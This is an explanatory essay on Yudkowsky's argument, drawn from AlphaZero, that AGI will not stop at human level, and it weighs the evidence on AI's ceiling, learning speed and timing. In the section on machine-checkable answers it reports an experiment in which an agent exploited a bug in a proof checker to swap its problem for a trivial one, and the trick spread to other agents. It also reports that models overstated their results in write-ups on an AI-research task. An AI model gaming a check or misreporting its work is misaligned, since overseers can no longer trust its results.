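# The AlphaZero argument that AGI will not stop at human level

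## What Yudkowsky argued and what AlphaZero did

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2022, he published an argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, will not stop improving when it reaches human ability. His evidence was AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. AlphaZero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and came to play better than the best human players.

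The argument is the first of 43 reasons that Yudkowsky (2022) gave in *AGI Ruin* to expect that AGI will be lethal. By "lethal" he means that people are not on course to build a safe AGI on the first attempt that matters, not that a safe AGI is impossible in principle. He would count any significant chance of survivors as success. Item 1 deals only with how capable AI can become and how fast, not with an AI's goals or with killing, but later items depend on it. In item 2, for instance, he argues that a sufficiently capable system could gain overwhelming power from a modest starting point, which would matter much less if AI stalled at the level of a clever person.

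### The text of item 1

The item is one short paragraph. Yudkowsky begins by observing that AlphaZero "blew past" everything people knew about Go after "a day or so" of self-play (training on games against itself). He says that anyone who had expected a Go program to reach human skill and then struggle because it could no longer learn from humans "would have relied on vacuum". AGI, he writes, "will not be upper-bounded" by human ability or by how fast humans learn, and a mind far above the human level could learn from less evidence than people need. He ends by denying that events will naturally, "by default, barring intervention", unfold on a timescale that makes it easy for people to react. MIRI later republished the list on its website with a new introduction and left this paragraph unchanged.

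Laid out as premises and conclusions, with the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. AlphaZero had the rules of Go and no human games, and after about a day of self-play it was stronger than any human player.
2. So a machine can go on improving after it has passed the people who might have taught it.
3. Nothing ties a machine's ability, or its speed of learning, to the human level in particular. (Unstated.)
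4. So AGI need not stop at human level when there is nothing more to learn from humans. This is the ceiling claim.
5. There is a limit to how much any learner can get out of a piece of evidence, but the limit is very high, and people fall far short of it. (The second half is unstated.)
6. So AI can learn faster than humans and from less evidence. This is the learning claim.
7. If AI is free of human limits on both ability and learning speed, human reaction times do not set its pace. (Unstated.)
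8. So nothing guarantees that AI passes human level slowly enough for people to react. This is the timing claim.

AlphaZero bears directly on the ceiling claim but supports the others much less. For the learning claim, Yudkowsky relies instead on information theory. Each bit of information that a reasoner could not already predict can eliminate at most half of the probability it had spread over the competing hypotheses. Twenty yes-or-no answers, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, could therefore pick one hypothesis out of about a million (2^20) equally likely ones. This is a limit on what an ideal reasoner could learn, and AlphaZero is a poor example of learning from little evidence because it played some 21 million games of Go. Yudkowsky gives no separate support for the timing claim in the item beyond the speed of AlphaZero's rise.

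### Whom the argument answers

Yudkowsky argues against the natural expectation that AI progress will slow sharply once programs reach human level. Much of machine learning consists of imitation, in which engineers collect examples of people doing something well and train a program to do the same. Such a program improves quickly while it has good examples to copy, but once it catches up with the people who produced them, it has no better examples to learn from.

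Go programs had seemed to depend on people in just this way. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, began by training on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. AlphaGo Zero was the first version to do without them (DeepMind, 2017). Quanta Magazine (2017) described this as removing a primary limit on how smart machines can become. The same worry has since returned with language models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes how developers now improve their training data: they refine text from the internet, pay experts to write out worked solutions, and have AI rebuild software that humans have already built. All of these methods rely on human work, and Forethought says there is none to draw on above human level. It expects the shortage to slow AI progress but not stop it.

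As a reply to this opponent, item 1 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, Yudkowsky claims only that the end of human teaching is not in itself a barrier. AlphaZero establishes this, since one counterexample is enough. On the strong reading, he claims that AGI will pass human level, and quickly. A single game can't establish that without a further reason to think that a learner can get from science, engineering or politics what AlphaZero got from Go.

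The wording of the list allows both the weak and the strong reading. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky presents the items as true statements chosen to contradict various false beliefs, and the weak reading is enough to rebut a false belief. But "will not be upper-bounded" sounds like a forecast, and the rest of the list depends on AI ending up far above people. In 2025 MIRI's *The Problem* explicitly defended the strong version, arguing that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to AI that substantially surpasses people at everything. It cites AlphaGo Zero's three days of training as evidence, but gives other reasons too. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

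Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its first chapter discusses whether intelligence has a practical ceiling, according to the online supplement's *Resources for Chapter 1*. Another page of the supplement, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, restates the Go example. AlphaGo learned from human games and still beat the best humans, and AlphaGo Zero learned from none and played even better. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "students can exceed their masters." They treat it as a separate question whether current architectures, training methods and data are good enough for this, so their version stays close to the weak reading.

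### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of each game in the form of a perfect simulator, which provides the legal moves in any position, the position each move leads to, and the result at the end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the few other things the program received. The network's inputs had the grid shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves set the amount of random exploration, and very long games of chess and shogi (Japanese chess) counted as draws. AlphaZero had no opening book, no sample games and no advice about what a good position looks like.

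The part that learns is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Given a position *s*, the network outputs a list of probabilities, **p**, one for each possible move (in Go, the 361 points of the board plus passing). It also outputs an estimate, *v*, of how the game will end for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The parameters start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first.

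Before each move, the program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. In training, it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and runs through possible moves and replies, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, moves that led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates *v* for that position, and the program adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path. After the last simulation, the share of visits that went to each move gives a second list of probabilities, **π**.

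This second list is generally better than the first. Suppose the network gives a probability of 40% to a capture that loses a large group of stones three moves later. Simulations that begin with the capture keep reaching positions with a low *v*, so later simulations mostly try other moves, and the capture may end up with a few per cent of the visits. The network's estimates are often wrong, but Silver and colleagues argue that the errors largely cancel when the search averages over many positions.

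The program picks its moves for both sides from **π** and plays the game to the end, where the rules give the result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Every position in the game now has a search result and a final outcome attached to it, and training adjusts θ so as to reduce this quantity, the loss:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The term (*z* − *v*)² penalises bad forecasts of the result. If the network valued a position at 0.8, the penalty is 0.04 if the player went on to win and 3.24 if the player lost. The term −**π**ᵀ log **p** multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when **p** equals **π**, so reducing it trains the network to predict, without searching, what the search took 800 simulations to find. The last term adds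 up the squares of all the parameters and multiplies the sum by *c*. This penalises large parameters, which discourages the network from memorising chance details of particular games. One training step adjusts the parameters on a batch of 4,096 positions, and a full run takes 700,000 steps. Throughout the run, the newest version of the network plays the next games.

In ordinary training, a human teacher supplies better answers than the learner's own, but AlphaZero gets them from its search at every level of skill. Once the network has learned from the search results, the next search starts from better guesses, wastes fewer simulations and finds even better moves. This loop could in principle reinforce its own mistakes, for example by overrating some type of position and steering towards it. The final result of each game counteracts this, because the rules determine the winner as exactly in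 games beyond any human's understanding as in games of random moves. The opponent also improves in step with the learner, so the games never become too easy to learn from. Nothing in the procedure depends on human skill, so there is no reason for improvement to slow at that level. The loop does require an exact simulator and an automatic, reliable score, both of which the rules of Go provide.

### How strong it became

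AlphaGo Zero had already mastered Go without human games by October 2017, and DeepMind reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a world champion. AlphaZero, which followed later that year, is a more general version of the same method. AlphaGo Zero had used the symmetry of the Go board to get eight training examples from each position by rotating and reflecting it. AlphaZero did not do this, because chess and shogi have no such symmetry. It learned all three games with the same algorithm and network design.

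DeepMind first published its results in a 2017 preprint. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2018 with revised figures, including a very different training time for Go. Both papers compare AlphaZero with AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that played the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for neural networks.

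| Go results | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* version |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after | 8 hours (165,000 steps) | 30 hours (74,000 steps) |
| Length of the full run (700,000 steps) | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Chips playing the training games | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Chips training the network | 64 | 16 |
| Match against AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 to 40 | 61% of games won |

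Yudkowsky's "a day or so" fits the 30 hours that AlphaZero needed to overtake AlphaGo Lee in the *Science* version. It also fits the 34 hours of the whole run in the preprint, but not the 13 days of the whole run in *Science*. The difference has some bearing on "blew past", because at 30 hours AlphaZero had only just drawn level with a program that people could still occasionally beat, and it had more than eleven days of training left. The ceiling claim would stand even if the run had taken a year. The length of the run matters more for the timing claim, and so does the number of chips, because a day of training on 5,000 processors is more than 13 processor-years.

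Neither paper includes a game of Go between AlphaZero and a human. The comparison with people is indirect, through AlphaGo Lee, which won four of its five games against Lee Sedol in March 2016 (Cussins 2017, *DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero Becomes Go Champion Without Human Input*). Based on games with one second per move, DeepMind rated AlphaZero above AlphaGo Lee on the Elo scale, which converts differences in rating into chances of winning. Five games against one man would be weak evidence on their own, but the later results are much stronger. AlphaGo Zero lost none of its 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee, and the fully trained AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero was almost certainly far better at Go than any person.

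AlphaZero's results in chess and shogi make it unlikely that Go was a special case. In the *Science* version, it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, then won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match. It overtook the shogi champion Elmo after two hours and went on to win 91.2% of their games. During its chess training, it also discovered by itself the most common human openings, which people had worked out over centuries.

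DeepMind was fairly cautious about how widely the result applied. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggested that the method might master any game of perfect information (one in which both players can see everything relevant). They added that AI systems highly skilled at one task still often failed when the task changed slightly. AlphaZero itself needed a separate training run for each game.

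Before he wrote the list, Yudkowsky had granted in MIRI's October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who held that AI would advance gradually because ability depends on a large stock of knowledge about particular fields. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero played better without any of the knowledge humans had accumulated about Go. He allowed that Hanson's side could still answer that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast thinker would be slow to learn, but he asked them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

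## Whether AI can keep improving once it has learned what humans know

AlphaZero is a counterexample to the rule that a learner stops improving when it has no one left to learn from. But one counterexample doesn't show that AI can keep improving in every field. Whether AGI will pass human level depends on how closely other fields resemble Go, and on what can replace the features of Go that they lack.

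### What self-play needs

The most obvious requirement is a simulator. AlphaZero could compute exactly where each move led, and trying a move took almost no time. Searching in an inaccurate simulator can do harm, because the search picks whatever scores best, and some of the best scores will come from the simulator's mistakes. A program that designed bridges in a simulator with too little wind would choose bridges too weak for real wind. DeepMind relaxed this requirement in 2019 with MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves and matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without using the rules in its search. But MuZero still had to play millions of games under the real rules, and nobody can run millions of trials when each one means treating patients.

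Go players can also see the whole board. In poker, the value of a bet depends on what the other players believe about cards they can't see, so a program can't value a position from the visible cards alone. If it bet high only with good cards, opponents could infer its hand from its bets. Hidden information makes self-play harder but not impossible. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) credits self-play with breakthroughs in poker and in StarCraft, a war video game in which players see only part of the map. But DeepMind's StarCraft program began by imitating human games.

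A clear winner is the hardest feature of board games to replace in other fields. Suppose a program wrote essays and a copy of it judged which were better. The copy would share the program's mistaken ideas about good writing, and training would reinforce them. Human judges could correct some of the mistakes, but only as long as they could tell which essay was better. Human judgment would then limit how far the program could improve, even if no human had written any of its training examples.

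Even with all these advantages, AlphaZero needed a separate training run for each game. The training method carried over from Go to chess, but an AGI would also have to carry over much of what it had learned.

### Whether AI can do without human knowledge

In his 2017 exchange with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky put great weight on AlphaGo Zero's success without human knowledge of Go. In MIRI's post, he took it as confirming his earlier verdict: "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." He understood Hanson to be arguing that those accumulated skills would prevent AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once.

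Hanson replied that computer science had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He was asking whether a single system could outgrow the rest of the world at a range of tasks as broad as the economy. In his experience, software for broad problems needs many tools, combined in complicated ways, so he considered another simple tool weak evidence for either side. He thought it more useful to look at how complex broadly capable systems turn out to be.

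Hanson's reply doesn't challenge the weak reading of the ceiling claim, since he never denied that machines could pass people in one field after another. It does weaken the inference from Go to everything else. The broadly capable systems that now exist partly support both men. A language model is a fairly uniform network that can handle law, programming and chemistry, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's. But language models got their breadth by absorbing an enormous amount of human writing. Nobody has yet built a broadly capable AI the way DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned Go from rules and random numbers without relying on human knowledge of the game.

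The ceiling claim can survive this. An AI may need human knowledge to get started and still go beyond it, as human students do.

### Whether there is much room above human level

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept what AlphaZero did but doubt that it is typical. People are limited at chess because they can't calculate far enough, so a machine that calculates further will beat them. Narayanan argues in slides of the same title that "most tasks aren't like chess." He considers the limits in writing intrinsic, and he says the limit in medical research is knowledge.

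Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction. Some events are partly random, so even the best possible forecaster will make some errors, and they think trained people are already close to the lowest possible error rate. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

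The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that there must be a limit, but that there is no reason to expect it at human level. The group, which expects AI to advance very fast, doubts that there is a single human level, because the best forecaster in a city will beat the best in a village. Professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters in 1980, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", people with exceptionally accurate records, who did better, and teams of them using weighting algorithms did better still. The group concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, because forecasting may be closer to its theoretical limit than, say, energy generation.

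The AlphaZero argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the limit must coincide with human ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor need only claim that there is little room for improvement beyond that level, and the history of forecasting can't show whether they are right. The way to find out is to see whether anything forecasts much better than the best people do.

So far, AI has caught up with professional forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with professionals on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though professionals still took the top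 four places in the individual ranking. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus contest, a bot was leading in August and AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the AI systems were compared with a human baseline that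 had not been updated since. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn. Metaculus avoids the problem by testing people and AI systems in the same season.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the same benchmark, gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. On market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which already reflects a crowd's estimate. None of the 527 entrants reliably beat it, and the two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median. If the best machine and the best people can both only come close to the market price, there may be little room to do better. But market prices are hard for anyone to beat, and AI had only just reached this level. The bots improved only slightly between spring and summer, which could be the start of a plateau or just one slow season. As of December 2026,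 the forecasting prediction still holds, but no longer by any margin. The persuasion prediction is harder to test, since a direct test would involve trying to talk people into harming themselves.

### Whether AI can form new concepts

Another possible limit is the "abstraction barrier" discussed in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence. Current systems learn mainly from text, which already describes the world using human concepts such as force and cause. Such systems may be excellent at recombining these concepts but unable to form new ones from raw observations. On this view, recent gains on tests reflect mastery of concepts people have already developed, and might not continue where new ones are needed.

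Genewein and colleagues imagine a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science that predates Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism. That seems right, but no individual of Newton's time could have done it either, since it took generations of people with instruments. A system could therefore fail this test and still be far above any single scientist. Genewein and colleagues also allow that many copies working together might become superintelligent even if each copy were held near human level. If AI has to form concepts from observation, they expect the speed of physical experiments to limit its progress.

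AlphaZero is the best-studied case of a machine with concepts that people lacked. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its chess network for patterns of activity associated with the plans it chose. They kept a pattern only if it helped another AI program, which did not know the concept, to solve chess positions. The pattern also had to be easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, a test that removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

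They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of world chess. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
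|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but there is not much data. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

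The individual puzzles are more informative. In one, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then retreated it to the natural square. In one line of play, that weakness allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still stand better. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's first bishop move "clever".

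A defender of the abstraction barrier could reply that provoking a pawn move with a bishop is an old idea. Schut and colleagues say that the concepts they found often combine known chess ideas in unfamiliar ways. People had also already divided AlphaZero's world into squares and pieces, so it didn't have to do that itself. The study therefore shows that a system can find useful ideas that the best human players had missed, but not that AI can invent something like the concept of force. Finding missed ideas may still be enough for AI to pass human level.

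### Where a machine can check the answer

Better ideas are of little use in training unless something can recognise them as better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Above human level, there are no human solutions to compare with, and people may be unable to judge the work or too slow to judge enough of it. An automatic score can replace human judgement, but an AI under strong pressure to raise the score may find a flaw in it. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap its problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents protested, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. AlphaZero could not exploit its score in this way because it had to win the game to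 get a winning score.

Developers have made the most progress on tasks that can be scored reliably. A language model first learns to predict the next word of human text, which is imitation. Later, it makes many attempts at tasks whose results can be checked, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. A machine scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. As in self-play, no person has to show the model how to do the task, so it can discover methods that nobody taught it. Genewein and colleagues compare AlphaZero's training to the next step, in which a model spends extra computing power improving its own answers and then learns from the improved versions. Repeatedly training a model on its own output can make it worse unless the output is first improved or selected in some way.

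Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics. It wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The unfinished proof corresponds to the board position, each proof step is a move, and a complete proof that Lean accepts is a win. But mathematics has no opponent that improves along with the learner, so DeepMind needed another source of suitably difficult problems. It used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved, although it needed up to three days and contestants had only hours. This showed that the method could work outside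 board games, but not yet that AI could surpass the best mathematicians.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the manuscripts fell into 372 groups of related results and that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Genewein and colleagues note that many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

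This is better evidence on the ceiling claim than AlphaZero in one important respect. AlphaZero never depended on human knowledge, so it couldn't show what happens when a system that does depend on it runs out. Language models start from human text, and here one produced mathematics that no person had written down. Not all of AI's recent results were on neglected problems. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. The models may have done all this by recombining human concepts with superhuman speed and memory, but if so, the abstraction barrier did not keep them at human level.

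Results in AI research were much weaker that same month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the human method. Inventing the idea therefore can't have been the only difficulty.

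Whether a task can be checked does not fully explain where AI surpasses people. Epoch AI's task also had a score, since the models could measure how much each new method improved training. But each measurement required an experiment, whereas checking a step in a proof is exact and takes little computation. A system may need a score that is both reliable and easy to compute before it can improve as AlphaZero did.

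The two results are also hard to compare directly. OpenAI's model produced results on roughly one problem in eleven, and the public saw the successes. Epoch AI set a single target, chosen because human researchers had already succeeded at it. Failure on one problem picked from OpenAI's 4,000 would not have been surprising, and a human researcher with the same budget might not have matched the published method either. OpenAI's model, which was unreleased, may also have been stronger.

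Some research can't be scored automatically. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, lists a lack of creativity and judgment among the current limitations of AI agents at such work, and leaves open how quickly more targeted training could overcome them. These limitations are evidence that AI is still below human level at open-ended research, but not that it will stop at human level. The sign of a ceiling would be rapid progress that levelled off once AI had caught up with the best people. Of the fields discussed here, only in forecasting has AI come close enough to the best people to start looking for such a plateau.

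## How fast an AI can learn, and from how much evidence

The claim that AI can learn faster than humans and from less evidence conflates three quantities: elapsed time, experience and evidence. Experience is the number of games, miles or sentences a learner goes through. Evidence here means observations that give the learner information about the world that it couldn't have worked out from what it already had. AlphaZero learned Go in little time but from a great deal of experience, and it needed no evidence beyond the rules of the game.

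### Hours, chips and games

In the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours of training, with 5,000 chips playing its training games. That is 40,000 chip-hours, or about 4.6 years on a single chip. The 30 hours in the *Science* version equal about 17 chip-years. AlphaZero's speed came largely from running many machines at once. That is still an advantage over humans, since nobody can make a child learn Go faster by adding more brains.

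AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go in the preprint's training run, about 170 a second. It passed AlphaGo Lee a little under a quarter of the way through its training steps, after about 5 million games if they accumulated steadily. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played around 50,000 games in his life, which would mean four or five a day for thirty years. By that estimate, AlphaZero had played about 100 times as many games as Lee when it overtook AlphaGo Lee, and 420 times as many by the end of training. If Lee had played only 10,000 games, the ratios would be five times larger.

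This comparison somewhat understates how efficiently AlphaZero learned. Lee learned from teachers and from the records of earlier masters, whereas AlphaZero had to work everything out without either. Far more than 420 professionals have contributed to human knowledge of Go, so AlphaZero may have needed fewer games than humanity did as a whole.

People also replay games in their heads, and each replay could be counted as extra experience. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that the tens of millions of games remain important for understanding AlphaZero however human replay is counted. The commenter adds that people replaying a memory mostly aren't paying attention to the outside world, so replay partly takes the place of new experience. For practical purposes, the number of real games, drives or experiments matters most, because each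 one takes time and money outside a simulator.

The number of games a program needs can also fall quickly. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* estimates that the version of AlphaGo that played Lee had learned from 100 million games or more, plus 160,000 games by human experts. Less than two years later, AlphaZero overtook that version after about a twentieth as many games, by the preprint's figures.

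### What self-play can find out

The rules of Go determine the best move in every position. The board is finite, neither player has hidden information and nothing depends on chance, so a computer with unlimited time could follow every possible game to its end and work backwards. Self-play let AlphaZero approximate the best moves without following every game, and it required no observations of anything outside the game.

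*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard information theory has trouble describing what AlphaZero learned. One standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. AlphaZero's trained network is large, but anyone with the rules, the training code and the same random numbers could reproduce it. If a short program generates the random numbers, then by this measure the network contains hardly more information than the code, even though it plays far better than any human.

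Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to the assumption that the learner has unlimited computing power. Such a learner would gain nothing from self-play, because it could already work out everything that follows from the rules, but one with limited computing power can gain a lot. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a computationally limited learner can extract from data, and argue that computation alone can increase it.

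Mathematicians do something similar when they derive theorems from axioms, so AI's recent mathematical results are further evidence that machines can work out consequences quickly. But a proof doesn't require new observations either. By contrast, if existing knowledge doesn't settle whether a new drug damages the liver, someone has to test the drug. AlphaZero is strong evidence that a machine can think faster than people, but it gives little direct support to the claim that a machine can learn from less evidence.

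### How much one observation can teach

Yudkowsky supports that part of the claim with the information bound. In item 1, as worded on MIRI's website, each such bit can eliminate "at most half" of the probability. This is slightly too strong, because a surprising answer can eliminate much more. He had stated the bound correctly in 2008 in *That Alien Message*, where he wrote that an additional bit "cannot be expected to" eliminate more than half.

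An outcome with probability *P* carries log₂(1/*P*) bits of information. Suppose that eight hypotheses are equally likely, and a test shows whether the third is true. A yes has a probability of one in eight. It would eliminate seven eighths of the probability and carry three bits. A no would eliminate only one eighth and carry about 0.19 bits. On average, the test yields 0.54 bits. More generally, if the probability of a yes is *p*, a yes-or-no test yields on average

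*H*(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when *p* is one half. If each hypothesis predicts the answer with certainty, the share of probability that the test can be expected to eliminate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than half.

Singling out one of 2²⁰ hypotheses takes at least 20 yes-or-no answers on average, but a lucky guess could provide all 20 bits at once.

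A cheap camera records millions of bits a second, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that this figure greatly overstates how much room the bound leaves for learning faster than people do. Pixels that the learner could have predicted from their neighbours add no information, and a recording provides no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

*That Alien Message*, a story by Yudkowsky, is about how much a better reasoner could do with limited evidence. In a world where potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours, stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, at one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. After ten years of work, they have two main theories, one of which is that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The first 128 bits of a second grid favour that theory, and after a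 few more grids, people have worked out much of the physics of another universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He adds that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

The story is fiction, so its author decides how much people can deduce, but they still need evidence. A whole civilisation thinks for ten years and can't settle on one theory until the second grid arrives. After the third, it has to make a major change to its equations. Evidence also limits what the apple can show. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect, so three frames could not show that general relativity was true. A superintelligence might well still think of the theory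 because its laws are simple, but Yudkowsky claims only that it would be one hypothesis among others.

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical ideal of learning in which the learner considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express. It gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight at first, then adjusts the weights as observations come in. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, uses this method to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, say that Solomonoff induction makes the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable environments. In this sense, it is the most data-efficient learner possible.

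But no computer can carry out the full calculation that AIXI requires. Programs can approximate it, but Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions would need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. The guarantee is also about average performance, so a specialised learner can do better on a particular set of tasks. AIXI therefore shows that nothing in the theory of learning sets a limit at the human level, but not how far above that level a machine we could build would be.

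### Learning in the open world

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that outside games, the pace of learning depends mostly on real-world constraints. They compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero's loop took a few hours, while the cars' took over two decades. Unlike a losing move in self-play, a driving mistake can kill someone, so safety limited how much developers could expand the driving from one round to the next.

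They expect the same problem wherever AI has to go beyond existing human knowledge. Progress in medicine or economic policy will probably require experiments on people and organisations, and they think societies will not and should not let these expand rapidly. Some experiments are also inherently slow. Genewein and colleagues note that chemical reactions take a certain time, and that nobody can simulate organisms, weather or economies precisely enough to replace observing them. If a drug trial has to follow its patients for five years, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster will still wait five years for the result. It could run many trials at once, but any trial whose design depends on an earlier result would have to wait for that result.

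Yudkowsky anticipated some of this in the 2017 post MIRI published. He pointed out that people had all the facts they needed for Go from the beginning and still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. So slow human progress in a field doesn't prove that the facts were hard to get. He also argued that people pick up hard-won facts from one another, and saw no reason an AI couldn't do the same.

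Language models have borne out the second point, since they absorb more text than any person could read. But reading provides only facts that someone has already discovered. Slow thinking probably causes more of the remaining delay in science in some cases than in others. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915 with very little new data, and a faster thinker might have had the theory years earlier. Astronomers then had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to test its prediction about the bending of starlight.

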